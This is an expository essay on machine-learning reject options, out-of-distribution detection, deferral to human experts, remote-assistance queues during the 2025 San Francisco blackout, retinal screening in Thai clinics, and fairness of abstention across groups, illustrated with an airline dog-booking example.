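Erlygin and colleagues developed a score, MPRisk, that keeps the three errors apart. It does not change what the system accepts. It ranks decisions that the system has already made, so that a person can check the riskiest first. For an accepted input, the score is

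*λ*_FA × (chance that the input is unknown) + *λ*_ID × (chance that it belongs to another known class).

For a rejected input, the main term is *λ*_FR multiplied by the chance that the input belongs to a known class. A fourth term, with its own weight, flags rejections of poor-quality inputs, because a blurred photograph of a Labrador can look very much like an unknown input.

Suppose the form accepts two dogs as Labradors. The first has a 15% chance of being an unlisted breed and a 5% chance of being another listed one, and the second dog's chances are reversed. If both errors count equally, each dog scores 0.20, its overall chance of an error. If the airline considers accepting an unlisted breed four times as bad as mistaking one listed breed for another, the first dog scores 0.65 and the second 0.35, so the clerk should check the first dog before the second.

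These weights look like measures of how bad each type of error is, and Erlygin and colleagues say that a user can interpret them that way. But in their experiments, a computer search chose the weights that gave the best overall ranking on a sample of decisions with known outcomes. The people whom the errors would harm had no say in the choice. On one set of face images, the search raised the quality of the ranking from 0.44 with equal weights to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

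On a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, almost all of the system's errors were false rejections, so the search gave little weight to false acceptance. Compared with equal weights, the AUROC for finding false rejections rose from 0.53 to 0.90, while the AUROC for finding false acceptances fell from 0.77 to 0.20, much worse than guessing. A reviewer who started at the top of the list would reach most of the false acceptances last. Weights chosen this way reflect how common each error is in the sample, so a rare error can have almost no effect on the ranking, however serious it is. Erlygin and colleagues suggest that users who consider some errors more harmful than others could adjust the weights accordingly.

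### The 95% convention

To compare tests, researchers usually set each one to accept 95% of known inputs, then report what share of unknown inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines the measure this way. The convention fixes the false rejection rate at 5% and lets the false acceptance rate vary.

Some work does the reverse. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold to catch at least 95% of anomalies and reports how many normal inputs trigger a false alarm. On the booking form, the first version would limit the inconvenience for owners of listed breeds, and the second would limit the danger for unlisted dogs. Both versions are called "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", so a reader cannot tell from the name alone which group has the guarantee.

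A shared threshold lets researchers compare results, but a developer who copies it into a product has decided that wrongly rejecting one known input in 20 is acceptable, whatever the product does. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of welding, calls the shared threshold "one arbitrary threshold". *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to derive the threshold from how harmful it is to reject a known input and how harmful it is to accept an unknown one.

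The practical effect of the 95% setting depends heavily on how common unknowns are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, passes 95% of the known ones and catches 80% of the unknowns:

| | 1% unknown | 20% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Unknown inputs | 100 | 2,000 |
| Known inputs rejected | 495 | 400 |
| Unknown inputs rejected | 80 | 1,600 |
| All rejected inputs | 575 | 2,000 |
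| Share of rejected inputs that are known | 86% | 20% |
| Unknown inputs accepted | 20 | 400 |

When unknowns are rare, 495 of the 575 inputs labelled "unknown" are actually known, so the label is usually wrong. The label is right four times out of five when unknowns make up a fifth of the inputs, but the system then accepts 400 unknowns as known instead of 20.

Using the same threshold in both columns also implies very different error costs. The odds that an input is unknown rise from 1:99 in the first column to 1:4 in the second, so at any given score, unknown inputs are about 25 times as common relative to known ones. If the threshold minimised expected costs in the first case, keeping it in the second makes sense only for someone who now considers a false acceptance about 25 times less serious, relative to a false rejection, than before.

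### What the training data cannot reveal

An airline would therefore need to know how common unknowns are, which it cannot learn from its training data because they contain no unknowns. The share may also change from week to week, for example if a breed becomes popular or someone uploads photos of furniture. MPRisk's calculations start from the assumption that half of all inputs are unknown. Erlygin and colleagues say that earlier work found the underlying estimates robust to this number, but the share on a real booking form would probably be much lower.

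The airline can't work out the share from only the number of photographs its form rejects. In the first column of the table, that number is 575. But a form that received 5% unknowns and caught only 20% of them would also reject 575: 475 known inputs and 100 unknown ones. The clerk's queue would be the same length, but the form would let 400 unknowns through instead of 20. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to check a sample of the photographs that the form accepted.

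The kind of unknown matters as much as the number. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that it is provably impossible to detect all unknowns without making assumptions about them. A method that works on one kind can always fail on another. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), one group of detectors had an average AUROC of 0.93 on the kind of unknown used to fit them, but 0.76 on kinds held back. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features improved the distance test by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed the unknowns to identify those features, and the best features for one set of unknowns made the test worse on others. Developers can test with stand-ins for the unknowns, but the result depends on which stand-ins they choose.

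Many papers report only AUROC, which averages over all thresholds and so avoids choosing one. This is fine for comparing scoring methods, but a working system has to use one threshold, and AUROC doesn't indicate which one or why. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common unknowns are, so it would be the same in both columns of the table. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that it can look too optimistic when unknowns are rare.

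A system with a high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs as known. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested systems that identify individual dwarf statues from photographs. The best of three encoders had an AUROC of 0.926, but with a threshold that accepted 90% of the known statues, it also gave a known statue's name to 21.6% of the unknown ones. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) questions whether AUROC and the 95% measure are enough to judge a safety-critical system, and also reports the share of "unknown" labels that are correct. In the example above, that share is 14% in the first column and 80% in the second.

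### Unknowns that resemble known classes

Boxers are a harder problem than chairs because they share many features with the listed breeds. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) studied this kind of unknown in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, using three collections of images. They split the 200 bird species in the first and the 100 aircraft models in the second evenly into known and unknown classes. The third had 500 known ImageNet classes and 49,000 images from similar unknown classes.

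They looked in particular at confident false acceptance, the share of unknowns that the system accepts among those to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.9. On the birds, a threshold on the highest probability accepted 16% of all unknowns but 44% of the high-confidence ones. Human review is least likely to catch these errors, because many systems send only their low-confidence cases to a person.

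When Chen and colleagues replaced ResNet50, an older encoder, with the stronger DINOv2, the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly rose from 10% to 50%, but confident false acceptance also rose, from 48% to 87%. The stronger encoder gives the classifier more detail, which raises its confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. The 48% and 87% come from different groups of images, because each encoder is confident about different unknowns, so the increase does not mean that DINOv2 accepted more unknowns overall.

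Newer encoders do not always have this effect. In the statue experiment, DINOv2 accepted 38.3% of unknown statues and its successor, DINOv3, accepted 21.6%, when each accepted 90% of known statues. Li and colleagues also found that larger models are better at separating known classes from similar unknowns, but that progress is very slow. With the largest model they tested, even a detector trained on examples of the unknowns had an AUROC more than 5 percentage points below a perfect score.

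Chen and colleagues propose a stricter test called EGUR-A, which checks the evidence for the particular class that the classifier has chosen. For a boxer labelled "Labrador", it would check four things: whether the photograph is close to real Labradors in the training data, whether it is clearly closer to them than to any other breed, whether most of its nearest neighbours are Labradors, and whether the average Labrador is clearly nearer than the average of any other breed. The weakest of the four counts, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. EGUR-A then combines this with a measure like ViM's. The table compares three tests at thresholds that reject the same share of known images:

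| Images | Known images rejected | Confident unknowns accepted: highest probability | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| ImageNet | 24% | 85% | 36% | 34% |

EGUR-A does best in every row, though its lead over ViM is small on the ImageNet images. On the aircraft and ImageNet images, it accepts slightly more unknowns overall than ViM because it is aimed at the confident ones. Chen and colleagues use only known images to choose how much weight to give each part of the test. They acknowledge that the best weighting depends on which similar unknowns turn up, which nobody knows when a system goes into use.

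To get the low figures for aircraft, the system also has to reject 70% of the aircraft it knows. At that rate, seven in ten owners of listed breeds would have to wait for the clerk so that fewer boxers ended up in the hold. For statues, *Which Dwarf Is This?* replaced the similarity to the best match with the gap between the best match and the second best. This roughly halved false acceptance while the system still accepted 90% of the known statues. The gap helps when an unknown statue resembles two known ones about equally, but a boxer that looks like a Labrador and like nothing else on the airline's list would still be accepted as a Labrador.

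## Handing the unrecognised case to a person

The clerk never sees a photograph of a boxer that the form has accepted as a Labrador. Photographs that the form rejects usually go to the clerk, on the assumption that a person will do better with them. This is reasonable for an unfamiliar breed, but less so for a photograph too dark for anyone to read. Research on "learning to defer" compares the machine with the person instead of assuming that the person will do better.

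### Where the person does better

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and is bad at detecting the unpigmented kind. A model with an ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as

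*L* = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} × 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ].

*h*(*x*) is the classifier's answer, *m* is the person's and *y* is the correct one. The system hands the case to the person when *r*(*x*) is 1. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and E means the average over all cases. *L* is the share of cases that end in a wrong answer, whoever gave it.

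To minimise *L*, the system should hand over an input when *q* ≤ *e*, where *q* is the classifier's chance of being right about it and *e* is the person's. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and the person's time as a loss of *c*, the condition becomes *q* ≤ *e* − *c*. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of (1 − *e*) + *c*, which varies between inputs. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches coincide when the person's expected loss is the same on every input.

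Suppose the clerk's time costs 0.10. The table compares the booking form's threshold of 0.70 with the deferral rule:

| Photograph | Form right | Clerk right | Threshold of 0.70 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pug half hidden by a sofa | 50% | 95% | Clerk | Clerk |
| Dog in near darkness | 60% | 50% | Clerk | Form |
| Long-haired dachshund | 80% | 98% | Form | Clerk |
| Ordinary Labrador | 98% | 99% | Form | Form |

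Under both rules the clerk sees two photographs, but the expected loss over all four is 0.97 with the threshold and 0.69 with the deferral rule. With the threshold, the clerk wastes time on the dark picture and never sees the dachshund, which the clerk would almost certainly have recognised.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In one of their examples, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between categories. Trained on both groups, the classifier separates the categories badly in each. It does better if it learns only the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. But such a classifier may be poor at the cases it normally hands over, so its answer is a bad substitute when the expert is away.

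The rule needs a record of the person's past decisions and the correct answers. An airline could collect that record for dachshunds, but it can't have one of how well the clerk handles a kind of input that has never arrived. The early evidence also came mostly from artificial experts. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts for chest X-rays, although they had real human labels for some ordinary photographs.

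Real helpers make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven self-driving companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB finding about a Waymo robotaxi. The car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information.

### Tired and busy experts

A person's accuracy also depends on how many cases they have already reviewed. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) mentions a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when 50 is typical. One of the paper's simulated experts improves from 80% to 95% accuracy during a warm-up, then falls towards 50%. The proposed system tracks the person's workload and gives the AI more of the cases as the person tires. It was more accurate than earlier methods that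 handed over the same share of cases. But the fatigue curves were simulated and did not allow for recovery during a session.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue for expert review. Its system compares the expected penalty for a language model's error with the penalty for giving the experts one more case, including the delay to later cases. In a simplified version, the penalty might be 5 for a wrong answer, 1 for a review and 0.1 for each minute of waiting. If the queue is empty, the system should hand over any question the model has more than a 20% chance of getting wrong. If the wait is 20 minutes, the cut-off rises to 60%. Whether a question goes to an expert therefore depends partly on how busy the experts are. When the queue is full, the system gives the model's answer, however doubtful it is.

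Saketos and colleagues' system gets feedback on whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the question. If its initial estimate of the model's accuracy were too high, it would send experts too few questions to correct that estimate. The system uses a low estimate until reviews show otherwise, so it sends more questions to experts at first.

Their analysis assumes that experts are always right and that questions arrive independently. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) instead limits each person's workload over the long run. Neither approach covers the case where many inputs become hard to recognise at once.

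### A queue after a sudden rise in requests

A fleet of 2,000 driverless cars, each with a 2% chance of asking for help in any minute, would send staff about 40 requests a minute. The staff can clear 60. If the cars run into trouble independently, requests will seldom exceed 60 a minute and will practically never reach 90.

Then an event affects every car and raises the chance to 4.5%. Now 90 requests arrive each minute and staff still clear 60, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 600/60 = 10 minutes. Four minutes into the surge, the wait has already reached two minutes and is still growing.

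Even if requests then return to 40 a minute, staff reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need another half an hour to clear it. The 3,000 requests affected wait five minutes on average. Over the whole day, requests average only about 41 a minute, or 68% of what the staff can handle. A manager who planned from the daily average would think the team had plenty of spare capacity.

Staffing for 90 requests a minute would prevent the backlog, but more than half of that capacity would go unused on average. It would cost less to apply one answer to many cars, since their requests all concern the same thing, but a wrong answer would then also reach all of them.

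### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it could go, and the blackout caused what the company called a "concentrated spike" in these requests.

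Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The cars had few problems with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for human help rose well above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of Waymo's cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that were recorded as needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It did not publish the number of confirmation requests, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of the 7,000 crossings involved one.

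The city describes the effects on other people in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes.

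SFMTA acknowledges that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the blackout. The timing also suggests that the queue was only part of the problem. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car near the burning substation at about 2.20 pm, well before requests surged. Most incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service, because ending the rides did not clear its cars from the streets.

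Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Management and software are hard to separate here, since a shortage of staff blocked the road only because Waymo had programmed the cars to wait for an answer. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that companies were bad at sorting and assigning requests when there were too many of them. He also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may therefore release a car that cannot move until someone helps the one in front.

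Waymo introduced the confirmation check early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars and chose to be especially cautious. The rule may have been sensible then, because asking took only a few seconds. When hundreds of cars sent requests during one blackout, each request also delayed the others, but the cars kept sending them without allowing for slower replies. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

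Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that every car there has the same information and needs to ask less often. This is the shared answer from the queue example. Marking an area makes the cars more likely to cross without a check, so Waymo has accepted slightly more risk at each intersection in return for fewer blocked ones. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also described a system for prioritising urgent problems but would not tell city supervisors how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic.

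California also changed its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area electronically. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatchers who were on hold, but it does not cover requests from cars.

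Two later incidents also involved several cars at once, but they had different causes, and a map of blackouts would not have prevented them. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026).

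### Eye clinics in Thailand

Handing a case to a person can cause problems even without a surge. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in Thailand screen patients by photographing their eyes. The nurses used to send the photographs to specialists and could wait weeks for a result. Google developed a system that assessed the photographs within minutes, and *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on its use at 11 clinics.

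In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor in quality to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, and dim, blurred pictures were common. Rejecting them protected the system's accuracy, since a poor image can hide disease. But the study's rules required those patients to be referred to an eye specialist at a hospital, even if they had no sign of disease. They would have to travel and might lose a day's wages. Nurses had to retake photographs and explain the referral, and some discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared causing needless hardship.

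Nurses also complained that the system rejected some blurred images that they could read themselves. If they were right, a person at the clinic could have dealt with those cases at once, but the fallback sent them to someone much further away. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would look at an ungradable image and the patient's records before deciding whether to refer the patient. This made each rejection much less of a burden on the patient without changing the threshold for image quality.

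The share of ungradable images depends on the clinic as well as the software. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested another system in the United States. The system gave a result for 96% of participants, and staff could retake pictures and use drops to widen the pupil. This figure is a share of people, while the Thai figure is a share of images, so the two are only roughly comparable.

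*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger Thai trial of the Google system. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists who read the same images. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% received a referral for eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. This total shows how much work the hospitals received, but it does not separate patients with eye disease from those whose images were ungradable.

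### When nobody answers

Every handover needs a second default for when the person does not reply. In the Thai study, the second default was no assessment for patients who could not travel to the hospital. In Tempe, Uber's software held off braking and relied on an operator who was watching a phone. In San Francisco, the second default was to keep waiting, which became the main cause of delay at some intersections because so many requests went unanswered for so long.

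Other companies describe a more active response. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if a request went unanswered. According to the senator's report, several companies often design their vehicles to seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if the vehicles cannot communicate with staff in time.

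During the blackout, a car could have had a working link to Waymo's office and still have waited many minutes for a person. A rule that reacts only to a broken link would not have moved it. The Senate report concentrates on transmission delays, which Waymo put at 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for those abroad. Those delays matter in fast traffic, but they are tiny compared with a ten-minute queue. A time limit on the reply would cover both a lost connection and a long queue.

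Smith argues that the industry should classify a car partly by what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a suitable stopping place, it counts as level 4, which means it needs no human to rescue it. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably more accurate. A car also cannot wait indefinitely, as the flat batteries in July showed.

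The second default changes whether a handover is worthwhile in the first place. Take the dog with a 40% chance of being snub-nosed, for which a clerk's check costs 0.5, blocking the booking costs 0.6 and letting it through costs 3.6. If the clerk always replies, handing over is the cheapest choice. Suppose instead that a share *u* of cases gets no reply before the flight. The expected cost is then

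(1 − *u*) × 0.5 + *u* × (cost of the second default).

| Cases with no reply | Second default: block | Second default: let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.05 |

If the airline lets unanswered bookings through and more than about 3% of cases get no reply, it would do better to block this dog immediately than to hand the case to a person. If it blocks unanswered bookings, handing the case over remains slightly better at any reply rate, though owners may learn of the refusal only at the airport.

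An airline can measure *u* from its own records if it logs unanswered cases separately from the ones the clerk decided, but outsiders usually can't. All seven companies in the Senate investigation refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars, so the public can't work out how many requests a blackout or an earthquake would produce, or how many would go unanswered.

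## Which people the fallback falls on

The people waiting for the airline's clerk are rarely a random sample of its customers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers own common kinds of dog and 200 own rarer ones. If the booking form answers 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, its overall coverage is 90%, but three in ten owners of rarer dogs have to wait, compared with one in twenty of the others. The coverage gap, which is overall coverage minus the coverage of the group the form answers least often, is 20 percentage points.

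The airline can produce this gap even if it applies the same threshold to every photograph. The consequences are more serious when the inputs describe people, such as loan applicants or patients.

### How one threshold produces unequal queues

A system with few examples of a group has less reason to be confident about its members. O'Neill and Costello illustrate this in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) with the rule of succession. If *K* out of *N* past cases had some trait, the estimated chance that the next one has it is (*K* + 1)/(*N* + 2). If none of 3 past cases had the trait, the estimate is 20%, and if none of 100 did, it is about 1%. A system that answers only when it is at least 90% sure would answer for the group with 100 cases and abstain for the group with 3.

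O'Neill and Costello measured who belongs to such small groups in Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income. They grouped people who matched on every recorded feature and found that 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people. A model with a confidence threshold will therefore tend to abstain more often on non-white people.

Many classifiers pool small groups with larger ones, which usually improves overall accuracy but hides this shortage of data. People in a small group may then get confident answers that suit the majority better than them. Sparse data can therefore lead to immediate wrong answers as well as longer waits.

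Noisy records have a similar effect even in large groups. Suppose half the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan. In the first group, good records let the lender separate people with a 95% chance of repaying from those with a 5% chance. In the second, patchy records support only estimates of 75% and 25%. If the system answers only when it is at least 90% confident that someone will or won't repay, it answers for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues note in *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026) that past discrimination in lending can leave people with this kind of incomplete credit history.

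The third cause is poor calibration. If the system gives members of one group a score of 0.8 when it is right about them 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.9 sends them all to a clerk even though the system's accuracy for them is above the threshold. If it is overconfident about a group, it answers cases it should have handed over. Good calibration across the whole population does not rule out either error, because the errors for different groups can cancel out.

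### Abstention and accuracy gaps

Abstaining is supposed to leave a system with the answers most likely to be right. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that it can raise average accuracy while making a system less accurate for some groups. They chose five datasets that contain a misleading clue, meaning a feature that usually goes with the right answer but does not determine it:

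| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Accuracy for the worst group as the system abstained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Chest tube or other support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
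| MultiNLI | How two sentences are logically related | Negation words | Rose slowly |

Each group was defined by the right answer and the clue together. One group, for example, was patients who have fluid around the lung but no support device. On MultiNLI, when the system abstained on half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst. Accuracy rose for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

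Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a classifier trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It may then confidently classify patients who have fluid but no tube as healthy. These patients most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet, but the fallback won't send them to a doctor for review when the classifier's confidence is high.

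Jones and colleagues explain the results using the margin, which equals the system's confidence when its answer is right and the negative of that confidence when its answer is wrong. With a threshold of *τ*, the system abstains whenever the margin lies between −*τ* and *τ*. This removes low-confidence answers, both right and wrong, so whether accuracy rises depends on how many confident errors remain.

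In this invented example, the majority has 900 people and the minority 100:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 540 | 15 |
| Hesitant and right | 180 | 25 |
| Hesitant and wrong | 135 | 30 |
| Confident and wrong | 45 | 30 |
| Accuracy if the system answers everyone | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 92% | 33% |

Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 88%, so a developer who checked only the average would think the reject option was working well. But the minority is worse off, because the system answers fewer of its members and is wrong more often when it does.

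Jones and colleagues proved when this must happen for a broad family of margin distributions, which includes the normal distribution. Distributions in this family are symmetric, and the logarithm of their cumulative distribution function is concave for values below the mean. Each increase in the threshold then raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lowers it for a group that starts below 50%. CelebA fits this pattern, since accuracy for its worst group started below 50%. The theorem does not cover asymmetric distributions such as those for Waterbirds and the X-rays, where accuracy rose and then fell.

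They also compared each system with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the invented example, that system would be about 61% accurate for the minority instead of 33%. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than the imaginary ones, so the reject option favoured groups that already had accurate answers.

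A training method called group DRO reduced the problem. It trains the classifier to lower the loss of whichever group has the highest average loss. Once groups had similar accuracy without abstention, abstaining improved accuracy for all of them. But group DRO requires knowing each training example's group, which many datasets do not record. Jones and colleagues studied only the accuracy of the answers, and left the harms of abstaining and the fairness of unequal coverage to later research.

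### What later tests found

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested whether abstention evens out the decisions that groups receive. One of their tasks was to predict income from US survey data. They measured the gap between two groups in the share of people who received a positive prediction:

| Method | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions | Share of people answered |
|---|---|---|---|
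| Answer everyone | 22% | 18 points | 100% |
| Abstain at random | 22% | 17 points | 88% |
| Abstain on the least certain cases | 18% | 19 points | 83% |
| Answer everyone, with thresholds adjusted to close the gap | 23% | 3 points | 100% |

Abstaining on uncertain cases reduced errors but barely changed the gap between groups in the share of positive predictions. Adjusting the thresholds almost closed the gap, with slightly more errors. These results do not contradict Jones and colleagues, who measured accuracy instead. The gap also does not prove an error, because the groups' actual incomes may differ.

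Rosenblatt and Witter also found that the people who got answers from the systems differed from the whole population mainly in characteristics such as marital status and sex, but in most cases the differences were small. Unequal coverage is therefore a risk to check for, but not every reject option produces it on a large scale.

Rosenblatt and Witter retrained models with different limits on the depth of their decision trees. This hardly affected accuracy, but with one existing method for estimating uncertainty, the most affected person's score had a standard deviation of about 0.45 across these settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simpler methods reduced this to about 0.1. Under the unstable method, whether a person gets an answer or joins a queue can depend on a setting that the developer had no strong reason to choose.

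Novelty tests can be uneven too. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026) tried seven tests for spotting unknown seizure types in recordings of brain activity from 206 people with epilepsy. They treated four common types as known and four rare types as unknown, and set each test's threshold to wrongly reject about 5% of recordings of known types. The best test had an average AUROC of only 0.66 on the rare types, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

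To see how detection varied between patients, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues removed one common seizure type at a time from the training data, so that the correct response was to reject it. They then calculated how often a test rejected each patient's recordings of that type. The coefficient of variation of these rates (their standard deviation divided by their mean) ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. It would be about 1.7 if a quarter of the patients had the same rejection rate and the rest had a rate of zero. The tests often rejected a few patients' recordings but almost never rejected those of most patients, who would probably have received a wrong label instead of a referral to a specialist.

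One of the seven tests, GHOST, was designed to treat classes more evenly, but it did not significantly reduce the differences between patients. The study compared individuals and did not test for differences by sex, age or ethnicity. Some of its comparisons included as few as eight patients, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

### Methods for rejecting more fairly

Some reject options take account of groups, but they equalise different things. Lenders and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues that aims for "sufficiency", which means that a given prediction is equally reliable for every group. Yin and colleagues instead balance abstentions across groups, according to O'Neill and Costello. A bank could meet the first standard while sending far more people from one group to a clerk, or meet the second while making more mistakes about one group.

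Schreuder and Chzhen studied the best possible classifier that meets a fairness rule while abstaining on a limited share of inputs. They showed that some fairness rules, such as equal error rates across groups, cannot always be met if a classifier must answer every input. Abstention can therefore help or harm fairness, depending on how the developer chooses the inputs on which the classifier abstains.

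Lenders and colleagues' own method, IFAC, abstains when a prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. It begins by searching for suspicious patterns in a classifier's predictions. For example, the classifier might predict a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with one. If a person fits such a pattern, IFAC compares their prediction with the outcomes of similar people from a favoured group, such as white men, and from everyone else. It then acts as follows:

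| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Looks fair | Keep it | Send it to a person |
| Looks unfair | Send it to a person | Reverse it |

IFAC reduces differences between groups in error rates and in the share of positive decisions, but only among the cases it answers. It can show reviewers why it flagged a prediction, which a bare confidence score cannot. Reversing a prediction is riskier than sending it to a reviewer, because the person affected gets the opposite answer with no human check. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. IFAC also reverses some predictions when its limit on abstentions leaves no room to send every unfair one to a reviewer.

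O'Neill and Costello instead try not to abstain on people merely because their group is small. When a group has too few members to support a conclusion, their classifier relies on the broader groups its members belong to. It abstains only when the evidence rules out both possible answers. Suppose 100 people have identical records and exactly 50 have the trait. The sample is large enough to show that the true rate is near half, and giving all 100 the same answer would misclassify 50 of them. This approach should spare small minorities many needless abstentions, although the broader group may be a poor guide to them. It also works only with categorical data, so it could not handle the airline's photographs directly.

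### Withholding a prediction or adding a warning

None of these methods settles whether unequal abstention is lawful. Sargeant and colleagues examine this under UK law for systems that advise a person, such as a loan officer or a judge. They compare withholding uncertain predictions with "selective friction", their term for showing those predictions beside a yellow warning flag.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a prediction with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability *p*, it is

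*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.81 would affect every prediction with a *p* between about 0.25 and 0.75.

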